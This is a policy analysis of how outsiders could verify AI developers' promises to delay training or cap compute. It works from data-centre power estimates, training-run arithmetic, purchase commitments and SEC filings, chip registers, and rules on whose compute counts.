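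Revisions can also make estimates jump. Epoch AI states compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, its figure for Abilene rose from 509,000 to 764,000 on October 28, 2026, and to 1,019,000 on November 1. Epoch AI classed the first change as a revision and only the second as construction progress, so the doubling did not represent four days of growth. On November 6, it cut its figure for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 because it had revised its view of which chips were inside, though the site's estimated power hardly changed.

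An inspector in the building can read the chip models and serial numbers from the labels and count the racks. The count can still be wrong, mainly if the inspector does not see every room or if chips are moved after the visit. Inspection requires consent from whoever runs the building, often a landlord with other customers. Without inspection, the public record has large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of what it misses is probably in sites below 100 MW.

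### From megawatts to a training run

Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. Epoch AI's profile of the site, *Colossus 2*, estimates its IT power that month at 946 MW. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would be about twice the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known run. How long would Colossus 2 need to complete it?

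SpaceX's disclosures suggest that the site holds about three GB300 chips for every GB200. Epoch AI's figures for server power are 1,944 watts per GB300 and 1,833 per GB200, and it adds 14% for networking and other IT equipment. That makes an average of about 2,185 watts per chip:

946,000,000 W ÷ 2,185 W ≈ 433,000 chips

Each chip can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses. The whole site could therefore reach about 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second. No training run gets that much out of its chips, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI does not estimate real utilisation, so the 40% used here is an assumption:

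2.165 × 10^21 × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day

At that rate a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 13.4 days. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 13.4 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 10.7 |
| Utilisation of 30% | 17.8 |
| True power 1.4 times higher (1,324 MW) | 9.5 |
| True power 1.4 times lower (676 MW) | 18.7 |
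| H100 chips in place of Blackwells | 22.5 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed | 26.7 |
| Only a third of the site available | 40.1 |

All of these are shorter than the six weeks by which Anthropic said it would delay pretraining. Even if power were 1.4 times lower than estimated and utilisation only 30%, the run would take 25 days. On the central figures, a developer using the whole site could complete three such runs in a row during a six-week delay. A run would pass 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit on new runs in the previous section's example promise, in 16 hours.

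Observations of the site are much further apart than that. The dated entries in Epoch AI's construction history of Colossus 2 are between 41 and 192 days apart. Three runs of 10^27 FLOP would fit into the shortest gap and 14 into the longest. More frequent images would be of limited help, because the fans turn whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Telling those apart takes measurements inside the data centre. The site is also growing. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of the site's power to 1,246 MW, which would cut the central estimate for the length of a run to about 10 days.

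This kind of calculation works better for ruling things out. A company that could use only 20,000 H100-equivalents, far fewer than any frontier developer can use, would need two years to perform 10^27 FLOP at the same utilisation. Outsiders who trusted the count could therefore be confident that it had not finished such a run in six weeks.

### Owners, users and purposes

Most records of chips identify the owner, who is often not the user. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX has acquired. It does not know how they divide the site. A developer with a third of it could just about complete a 10^27 FLOP run within six weeks, but one with a tenth could not. For some other sites, Epoch AI is guessing who the user is. For example, it marks Meta as the "speculative" user of a large site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

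Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers was using in December 2025. The last column shows how long each would have needed to reach 10^27 FLOP if it had put all that compute into one run at 40% utilisation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% interval | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8 |
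| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 15 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 24 |

The evidence behind these figures varies considerably. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI checked the estimate based on it against one based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which gave a similar 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two methods agreed less closely, at 384,000 and 506,000. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors, which put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several innocent explanations, such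 as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but it widened its interval for Anthropic because of the discrepancy. For Google and Meta, most of the uncertainty is about how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI laboratory, which outsiders can only guess from scattered remarks.

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026, nine months after the date they describe. In those nine months, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX site with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. This added nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using in December, without anyone installing a chip. Contracts often show such shifts sooner than sales figures or satellite images do, which is one reason for outsiders to read them.

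Even a perfect list of chip users would not show what the chips are used for, since a developer can switch them from inference to training. OpenAI reportedly used about half its compute for inference in 2025, so it could have switched a large amount to training. A chip count shows the maximum compute a developer could use for training, which is useful mainly for checking promises about the number of chips, such as a pledge not to add any before a certain date.

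### Training across several sites

A developer can spread a frontier training run over several sites, so watching only the largest data centres, though simpler, could miss it. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites periodically exchange and combine what their copies have learned. These exchanges take time and need fast connections, so developers have preferred to keep chips together. Newer low-bandwidth methods reduce how much the sites exchange, which allows them to be smaller and further apart.

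A check based on site size could miss a large run split across smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* includes sites that will have roughly 100 MW of IT power or more when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Ten American sites of 95 MW would each fall just short, yet together they would have slightly more power than Colossus 2 had in September. If splitting the run reduced its speed by a fifth, 10^27 FLOP would take them about 17 days instead of 13. A limit on the size of any one site would therefore do little to limit a run, so the checker has to add up everything a developer can use, including the small sites that are hardest to find.

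Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look unusual beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth that size can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one a hundredth that size fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

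Electricity records have the same weakness. A 10 MW load that barely varies between day and night is unusual, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar loads. A 100 kW load does not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. New chips also pack more compute into the same space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips that takes up about half a square metre of floor and draws over 100 kW. About 55 such racks would amount to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

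At 40% utilisation, one hidden site of that size would need four years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 73 days to pass 5 × 10^25. Undeclared compute (compute that a developer can use but has not reported) therefore matters more when the promised limit is lower. As algorithms improve, smaller sites become worrying each year. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if the owner disguised the site, outsiders could not rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

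They were writing about governments, and a company is probably worse at hiding chips. It can't close the airspace above its buildings, and its suppliers, lenders and electricians would all know something. A developer that wanted to break a promise secretly would more likely rent chips in an ordinary, visible data centre under a contract that no outsider has read.

### Registers and location checks

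A chip register would replace much of this guesswork. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number when the chip leaves the factory, and later entries would show the buyer, the building where the chip is installed, and any resale, move or scrapping. A checker could then look up all the chips in the buildings a developer uses. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, six include tracking chips through production, and seven call for on-site inspectors.

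A register becomes inaccurate if chips move after its last update, so some proposals would have chips confirm their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and returns, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The check fails if someone extracts the key, and it can't distinguish between buildings in the same city. It reveals nothing about what the chip is computing, which makes it easy for a developer to accept but of limited use for monitoring training.

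Koopmanschap and Barten assess groups of measures and don't rank individual devices by readiness. They expect that tracking new chips from the factory, combined with controls on transfers and on chip plants, would already be sufficient, because so few plants exist and governments could halt production at any that refused tracking. They also think that inspectors, cameras, power measurements and controls built into chips could together prevent forbidden use at known sites, mainly because someone could switch the site off as a last resort. They expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail first. These judgements concern technical feasibility and leave out legal and commercial obstacles. Parts of the two systems they consider workable, chip tracking and the monitoring of known sites, are still unfinished, including reliable ways to monitor older chips that lack built-in security.

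For a voluntary promise, those omissions matter more than the engineering. No developer can make TSMC or Nvidia keep a public register, and none can halt a chip plant. But a developer could ask its suppliers and landlords to send an auditor the serial number of every chip they install for its use, and let the auditor visit a random sample of buildings to check the labels against that list. The auditor would still depend on the developer to name all its suppliers and landlords.

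Even a register that started late and covered only new chips could soon include most of the computing power ever sold, because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the register would include about 60% of the total after one year and 84% after two. The older chips would remain unregistered, however, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might stay unaccounted for. If one developer could bring together a million H100s, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 15 days.

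## Reading purchase commitments and capacity reservations

Muppidi and Huang explain in *Future in motion* that Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing power from other companies because they lack the money and credit history that Google or Meta can use to buy chips and build data centres. Outsiders can learn from the rental contracts about chips that have not been installed yet. Contracts reveal less about Google, which can train its models in its own data centres.

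### How developers buy compute

Most large deals are capacity reservations. The developer secures the right to use a provider's computing power, often years ahead, and usually promises a minimum payment in return. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Mint's *Explained* describes a clause requiring Anthropic to pay any shortfall.

Anthropic described its main deals in its October prospectus. The terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except for Google's amount, which Anthropic raised in an amended prospectus on November 2.

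| Provider | Amount | Until | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five years per lease | Must keep paying, except after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Owes the minimum anyway |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Can leave on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
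| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Owes the minimum anyway |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Can drop only what Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Pays only for delivered capacity, but can leave only if Nscale misses targets or breaks the contract |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Either side can end most of it if Lambda does not secure the building in time |

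Some contracts allow for expansion. Anthropic expects its agreement with the chip maker AMD to exceed $20 billion if Anthropic takes all the initial capacity, but the agreement sets no fixed dollar amount.

Other customers pay in advance or supply the chips themselves, so the provider contributes only the building, power and operations. Oracle's finance chief said the vast majority of the AI orders it booked last summer used one of these arrangements or a similar one, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. Customer prepayments covered about $11.4 billion of the $28.5 billion Oracle invested that quarter.

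Suppliers also help finance purchases of their own chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone fund a new company, which buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and if the sale raises less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would owe $13.5 billion.

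### Who sees which document

Normally only the two parties, their auditors and perhaps their lenders read the whole contract, so everyone else has to rely on the parts that are disclosed. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds that hold its shares, but some were from companies that sell it compute.

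A supplier's disclosures about a deal depend largely on how important the deal is to the supplier. SpaceX published the monthly price of its contract with Anthropic, while Google included a larger Anthropic contract in a total of hundreds of billions of dollars and named no customer. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about an earlier chip lease but wrote "a customer" in the corresponding SEC filing. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors could not find it in any of CoreWeave's filings.

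Regulators can ask companies to disclose more. In May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the text of its Anthropic agreement, which would have let outsiders read at least some of the terms. But the SEC protects investors, who need to know what a contract will cost or earn, so it has no particular reason to ask how many chips the contract covers.

### What the filings add up to

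Anthropic left its total commitment blank in its October filing, so Tom's Hardware added up the deals and arrived at $782–807 billion. Reuters had earlier reported $518 billion from a confidential September draft, in a story CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

The $264 billion increase from the September figure to the lower of the October figures does not reflect a month of frantic buying. Of that increase, $125 billion is for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Another $86 billion is for Nscale and Lambda, which the September sum did not include, although Nscale's deal dated from August. Only about $53 billion reflects larger amounts with the same partners.

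On November 2, Anthropic disclosed the figure it had left blank, $895.4 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). This total excludes the later Google chips. Excluding them from Tom's Hardware's lower sum as well leaves $657 billion, so the other $238 billion presumably comes mostly from deals that Anthropic mentioned in October but did not describe.

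Only $69.8 billion of the new $895.4 billion total, less than 8%, falls due within a year of September 30. About half falls due after 2030, and some of it as late as 2045. Another $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter, depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The total is therefore of little use for checking a six-week delay in training.

Cloud providers report their side of these contracts as remaining performance obligations, often called the backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but the provider has not yet earned. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, almost unchanged from June, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). A developer could still have reserved more capacity in that period, because the backlog shrinks as the provider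 delivers services, and this can offset a large new reservation. Microsoft's total also includes contracts for ordinary business software.

Providers rarely break the backlog down by customer, but Microsoft did in January, when it attributed 45% of its $625 billion backlog to OpenAI, as The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* reported. That put OpenAI's commitment at about $281 billion, which is useful to know because OpenAI has not published a prospectus.

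Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion at the end of August. Its customers include OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, according to Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026), and Oracle expects to turn only about half the backlog into revenue within three years. On a call with analysts, its managers gave figures that are more useful for checking developers' promises. According to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, they said that Oracle had delivered 850 MW of AI computing capacity in the quarter, including 131,000 chips at Abilene, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Few providers disclose this much about a site with one main user.

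### Reconciling Anthropic's capacity with SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX's accounts give some idea of how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic rents, in addition to the whole of Colossus 1.

In its third-quarter filing, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* notes that Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* puts total revenue for the quarter at $14.6 billion:

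$14.6 billion × 34.5% ≈ $5.04 billion, or $1.68 billion a month

This fits what the two companies have disclosed about their contracts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month under the first version. After several expansions, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which the companies expect in December. A payment between those two amounts suggests that SpaceX had delivered part of the additional capacity by the third quarter.

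To turn dollars into power, an outsider needs a price. Anthropic's deal with Nscale provides one, because CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion* gives both its value and its size, about 460 MW for six years:

$45 billion ÷ 72 months ÷ 460 MW ≈ $1.36 million per MW a month

At Nscale's price, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would have bought about 1,240 MW. Colossus 1 accounts for perhaps 280 MW, assuming about a kilowatt for each of its 280,000 H100-equivalents. That leaves 960 MW, slightly more than the 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated for all of Colossus 2 in September. But Anthropic shares that site with SpaceX and Cursor, so either Anthropic was also renting elsewhere or SpaceX charges more than Nscale.

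A higher price is more likely, because SpaceX rents on short terms and Anthropic says in its prospectus that short-term compute currently costs much more than long contracts. If SpaceX charged twice Nscale's price, Anthropic would have had about 620 MW in total, with 340 MW of it at Colossus 2, a little over a third of the site. Those 340 MW would still be enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP within six weeks.

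The accounts therefore confirm that Anthropic pays SpaceX for a great deal of compute, but they do not show how much. SpaceX could disclose the amount in one line by stating how many chips of each type it makes available to Anthropic.

Customers can also be hard to identify. SpaceX attributed another 16.6% of its revenue, about $2.4 billion, to a "Customer A", which may well have been buying rocket launches. Google is a plausible match because it reportedly pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for compute, or $2.8 billion a quarter. But if Customer A and the customer discussed above had bought only compute, they would account for all but $0.1 billion of the $7.56 billion that SpaceX's AI division earned, leaving almost nothing for Cursor and the division's other products.

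### Capacity that appears more than once

Press reports put SpaceX's deal with Anthropic at nearly $45 billion in May, up to $84.5 billion in September and up to $120.5 billion in October. These are successive versions of one arrangement, and adding them would give $250 billion, more than twice the maximum. The reported figures also assume that neither side uses its right to cancel. In its second-quarter results, reported by Fortune (2026), SpaceX put all its new cloud agreements at $14.1 billion, less than a third of the May figure for the Anthropic deal alone, probably because it counted only what its customers could not cancel.

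Several companies can also announce deals for the same data centre. In July, the data centre company Hut 8 said that an unnamed tenant had leased all of a 700 MW campus it planned in Texas. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, the tenant was Nvidia. Lambda then agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power from the site, using chips it buys from Nvidia. An analyst who counted Hut 8's lease, Lambda's chip purchase and Anthropic's reservation separately would count the same capacity three times.

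Leased chips cause a similar problem. The $63 billion that lenders are providing for Broadcom equipment will pay for chips that Anthropic then rents, so the debt and the rent both record the same hardware. The best way to avoid double counting is to count only at the last step, when a named developer gains the right to use specific chips at a specific site from a specific date. Public documents rarely give all of these details.

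### What a reservation proves

A signed reservation is good evidence that a developer expects to need the compute, because the developer will usually have to pay for it, but it does not show what the compute will be used for. Anthropic has increased its near-term obligations while delaying a pretraining run. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, an annual rate of about $22 billion, and is now due to pay more than three times that, $69.8 billion, within a year. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power this year and aims to double that next year.

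This is compatible with slower training if customers use the additional capacity. Anthropic says demand exceeds its compute, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. But Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of its compute spending in that period. If power is divided in the same way, that is about 2.3 of the 3.5 gigawatts, leaving 1.2 for customers. To double the total while keeping its own use at 2.3 gigawatts, Anthropic would have to raise customers' capacity from 1.2 to 4.7 gigawatts, nearly four times as much. That could happen at its recent rate of growth, but outsiders should not assume it without figures for how Anthropic divides its compute.

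A developer that delays a run but keeps its reservations can also resume whenever it chooses, with more chips than before. Giving up some of those reservations would make the slowdown harder to reverse, particularly while compute is scarce. From March, Anthropic could give SpaceX 90 days' notice that it is giving up all of its capacity there. That would be a much stronger sign of restraint than postponing a start date, though also far more expensive.

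Payments that continue regardless of use give a developer a reason not to leave chips idle. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $4.3 billion for six weeks of unused chips. With Amazon, the cost depends on when the parties measure the shortfall. If they measure it only at the end of the ten years, Anthropic could make up for six idle weeks with heavier use later and lose nothing.

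As long as customers are waiting for capacity, purchase commitments don't make a training delay very costly, because the developer can sell the computing power instead. If demand fell, the pressure to train would increase. The developer could train at almost no extra cost using computing power it had to pay for but could not sell, and a promise to hold back would be hardest to keep when the company most needed a better model.

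Financing terms can add to this pressure. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments, each available only once Anthropic reaches a set amount of computing capacity, so keeping a promise to stop adding chips could mean losing some of that money. Anthropic can also cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom at 9% interest. If it misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, adding $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Neither arrangement forbids a training pause, but a checker should know about both before judging how long a pause is likely to last.

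### What a checker should ask for

With a schedule of delivered and contracted capacity, a checker could answer most of the questions that the dollar totals leave open. For each provider and quarter, the developer would list the number and type of chips, their power, the site, the delivery date and any right to cancel or expand, with delivered chips listed separately from those still to come. If the developer had promised to add no chips before June, for example, the checker could see whether any deliveries were due in April or May and ask what would happen to them.

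The developer should also report new reservations soon after it signs them, since the SpaceX deal nearly tripled in value in five months and an annual report could have missed every change. The reporting requirement has to cover short-term rentals too. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute when demand exceeded its contracted capacity, and a company could use such purchases for a training run that never appeared among its long-term commitments. If the reporting threshold applied to the total contracted with each provider, a developer couldn't avoid reporting by signing many small contracts.

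A schedule written by the developer is still only the developer's own account. Financial auditors ask a client's bank to confirm the balance directly, and a compute auditor could similarly ask each provider to confirm what it has delivered and what it still owes. The developer would have to release its providers from their confidentiality obligations in advance. Some capacity would need confirmation from more than one company. Anthropic, for example, has leased about 401 MW of data centre capacity in Kentucky from TeraWulf for 20 years, starting in late 2027. If it fills the site with leased chips, the auditor will need confirmation from both TeraWulf and the owner of the chips.

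Providers may not be neutral sources of confirmation, since Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. An auditor also can only write to the providers it knows about. To find others, it could compare the confirmed charges with the total compute expense in the developer's audited accounts. If a developer reported $5.6 billion for a quarter and its listed providers confirmed $5 billion, the developer would have to explain the other $600 million. The comparison should use expenses rather than cash payments, because a developer may pay its rent by issuing notes to a supplier instead of sending cash. The comparison would still miss capacity that another company paid for on the developer's behalf.

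The checker should also read the terms on resale and deferral. Oracle says that when chip contracts expired last summer, customers renewed or bought all of them at prices 20% above the original ones, although most of the chips were at least four years old. In such a market, a developer allowed to resell its reservation could reduce its compute without losing much money. But the chips would go to someone else, perhaps a rival that had made no such promise. Deferral keeps the chips out of use for longer only if the provider does not rent them to someone else in the meantime. In both cases, the checker needs to know whether the developer can take the capacity back, and how quickly.

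Developers will object that these contracts are among their most sensitive documents. They reveal prices, preferred chips and plans for years ahead, and Anthropic's largest cloud providers are also its competitors. If Google learned what Amazon charges Anthropic, it could use that price in its next negotiation with Anthropic.

This is a good reason not to publish the contracts, but an auditor could read them in confidence and publish only totals, such as the number of H100-equivalents delivered and the number due in each of the next four quarters. A developer with audited accounts already shows its financial auditor many of the same documents. The totals could still reveal details of a contract. If Nscale's were the only contract signed in a quarter, the published total would rise by its 460 MW, and a rival that knew the price could work out the cost per megawatt. To avoid this, the auditor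 could publish exact totals only twice a year and, between those reports, state each month whether the developer had stayed within its promised limit.

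## Deciding whose computing power counts

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an Anthropic subsidiary, rather than the parent company, owes Broadcom the rent on leased AI chips. If Anthropic promised to limit its compute but named only the parent, someone could argue that those chips did not count. Hardly anyone would accept this for a subsidiary, but the answer is less clear for a cloud provider that owns part of the developer, or a contractor that trains a model on the developer's behalf. An auditor needs a rule for such cases before they arise, because afterwards the developer will have a reason to prefer one answer.

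### Relationships a checker has to cover

Subsidiaries should be the easiest to find, and Anthropic filed a list of its subsidiaries with its prospectus. But US securities rules let a company omit minor subsidiaries, defined by their finances rather than their computing power. The auditor should ask for the full list, because a subsidiary that rented a few thousand chips by the month could own almost nothing and still run useful experiments.

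A joint venture may have no controlling partner. If two developers each owned half of a company with 100,000 chips, a rule that counted only majority-owned companies would assign none of those chips to either developer. This could matter for Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan. Reuters notes that OpenAI is expected to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

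Some investors also supply compute. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If one of them shared unpublished research with a developer that had promised to slow down, the developer's models could keep improving while its chip count stayed within the limit.

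Contractors and research partners raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A data supplier may use its own chips to generate training material, and a university may run an experiment and pass on the results before publication. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers publish how they divide their compute. They count external compute among the loopholes that worry them most. One reason is that a company can benefit from it without explicitly lying. A report on the company's own chips could be accurate and still leave out work done elsewhere.

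### Use of rivals' models

A developer's staff can also use another company's model for their research. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, for example, applies to its own new models and would not stop a researcher from using one of OpenAI's. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that anyone verifying such a delay has to check whether staff are using other companies' models. They also have to check that nobody uses the new model as an ordinary customer would and then brings the research back into the company.

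Counting chips is a poor way to detect a developer's use of a rival's model, because the work runs on the rival's chips and the rival records it as serving customers. The amount of compute is also small. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.29 billion, or about 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. A developer that spent $100 million on a rival's frontier model would get a great deal of programming and analysis, but at that ratio it would use only about $15 million worth of compute. At the price Anthropic pays Nscale, that is 11 MW for a month, which would be smaller than the error in any estimate of the developer's total compute.

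A developer can also train its own model on a rival's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), an article from Barron's. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be $1.7–2.3 billion. Barron's thinks this probably includes payments from other AI labs that train on Claude's responses, but nobody has published their share. The estimate would also exclude any rival whose staff used Claude within the terms.

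### Four ways to draw the boundary

The simplest test is legal ownership, which counts a chip toward the company that owns it. Purchase records make this easy to check, but the test fails for developers that rent chips. For example, the Broadcom chips that Anthropic leases would count toward the financing company that owns them, even though that company doesn't train AI models.

Company accounting uses control to decide which businesses belong in a parent company's accounts. Under US rules, a parent includes another company if it holds most of the votes. It must also include some entities in which it lacks a majority, if it directs their most important activities and has a significant share of their gains or losses. The test is attractive because auditors already apply these rules. It would count the computing power of a developer's subsidiaries, but not that of independent suppliers.

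A third possibility is to ask who has the right to decide which jobs the chips run. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as treating its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so Anthropic can move a rented chip from serving customers to training without owning it.

The broadest test is benefit, which counts compute as a company's if the company gains from the results. It is the only one of the four tests that covers a contractor who uses its own chips for the work, but it could also cover almost anyone who does business with a developer.

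Anthropic's partnership with Amazon shows how far apart the answers can be. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips and data centres to train and run Claude. At Nscale's price, its minimum commitment to Amazon would buy an average of about 670 MW over the ten years:

$110 billion ÷ 120 months ÷ $1.36 million per MW a month ≈ 670 MW

Amazon may well charge less for its own Trainium chips, which would make the true figure higher. Amazon holds about 9% of Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term commitments covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity in early 2026. The table applies each test to a promise by Anthropic, and then to the same promise if Amazon had made it.

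| Test | Counted for Anthropic | Counted for Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | None | 670 MW |
| Control in company accounts | None, unless the contract counts as a lease | 670 MW |
| Right to direct the chips | 670 MW | None |
| Benefit from the results | 670 MW, plus any other Amazon chips that run Claude for Amazon's cloud customers | Up to 3.5 GW, or 315 MW in proportion to Amazon's stake |

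The exception for leases matters because Anthropic has different kinds of contracts. Reuters describes its commitment to Amazon as an infrastructure service obligation and its commitment to Broadcom as equipment leases. A test that followed lease accounting could therefore count the Broadcom chips but not Amazon's, even if Anthropic trained the same model on both.

Amazon's stake is also a poor measure of its influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are mainly strategic business partners. Amazon also has notes that could convert into another 11% of Anthropic. A contract caps Amazon's total stake at 12%, but Amazon can waive the cap. A rule that covered every investor with a stake of at least 10% would exclude Amazon today but include it after a small conversion, even though nothing about the chips would have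 changed.

Two developers that promise restraint need to use the same test. If Anthropic counted the chips it owned and Amazon counted the chips it directed, neither would count the 670 MW. Both would count it if they swapped tests. The right to direct chips seems the best basis for a cap, because it assigns a rented chip to the company that can start a training run on it. A cap on that basis would still need the accounting test to decide which companies belong to the group, and some version of the benefit test to cover work that others do at the developer's request.

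### How the remote-access rule defines a user

The US Commerce Department faced a similar problem with Chinese companies. Export rules stopped them from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

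Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the arithmetic. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Sheppard, converts this into chips. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,832:

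12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

This is very little computing power for frontier training. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need 53 years to reach 10^27 FLOP and more than two and a half years to reach 5 × 10^25. The threshold is low enough to cover companies that only run large models for customers.

Because the rule looks to the ultimate parent, a company cannot escape it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Data centres must also check whether their customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" from a covered country. BIS included this test so that companies could not avoid the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the test as extending the idea of an ultimate parent beyond ownership. On that reading, a Singapore company could be covered if a Chinese firm held 40% of its shares and had the right to appoint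 its managers.

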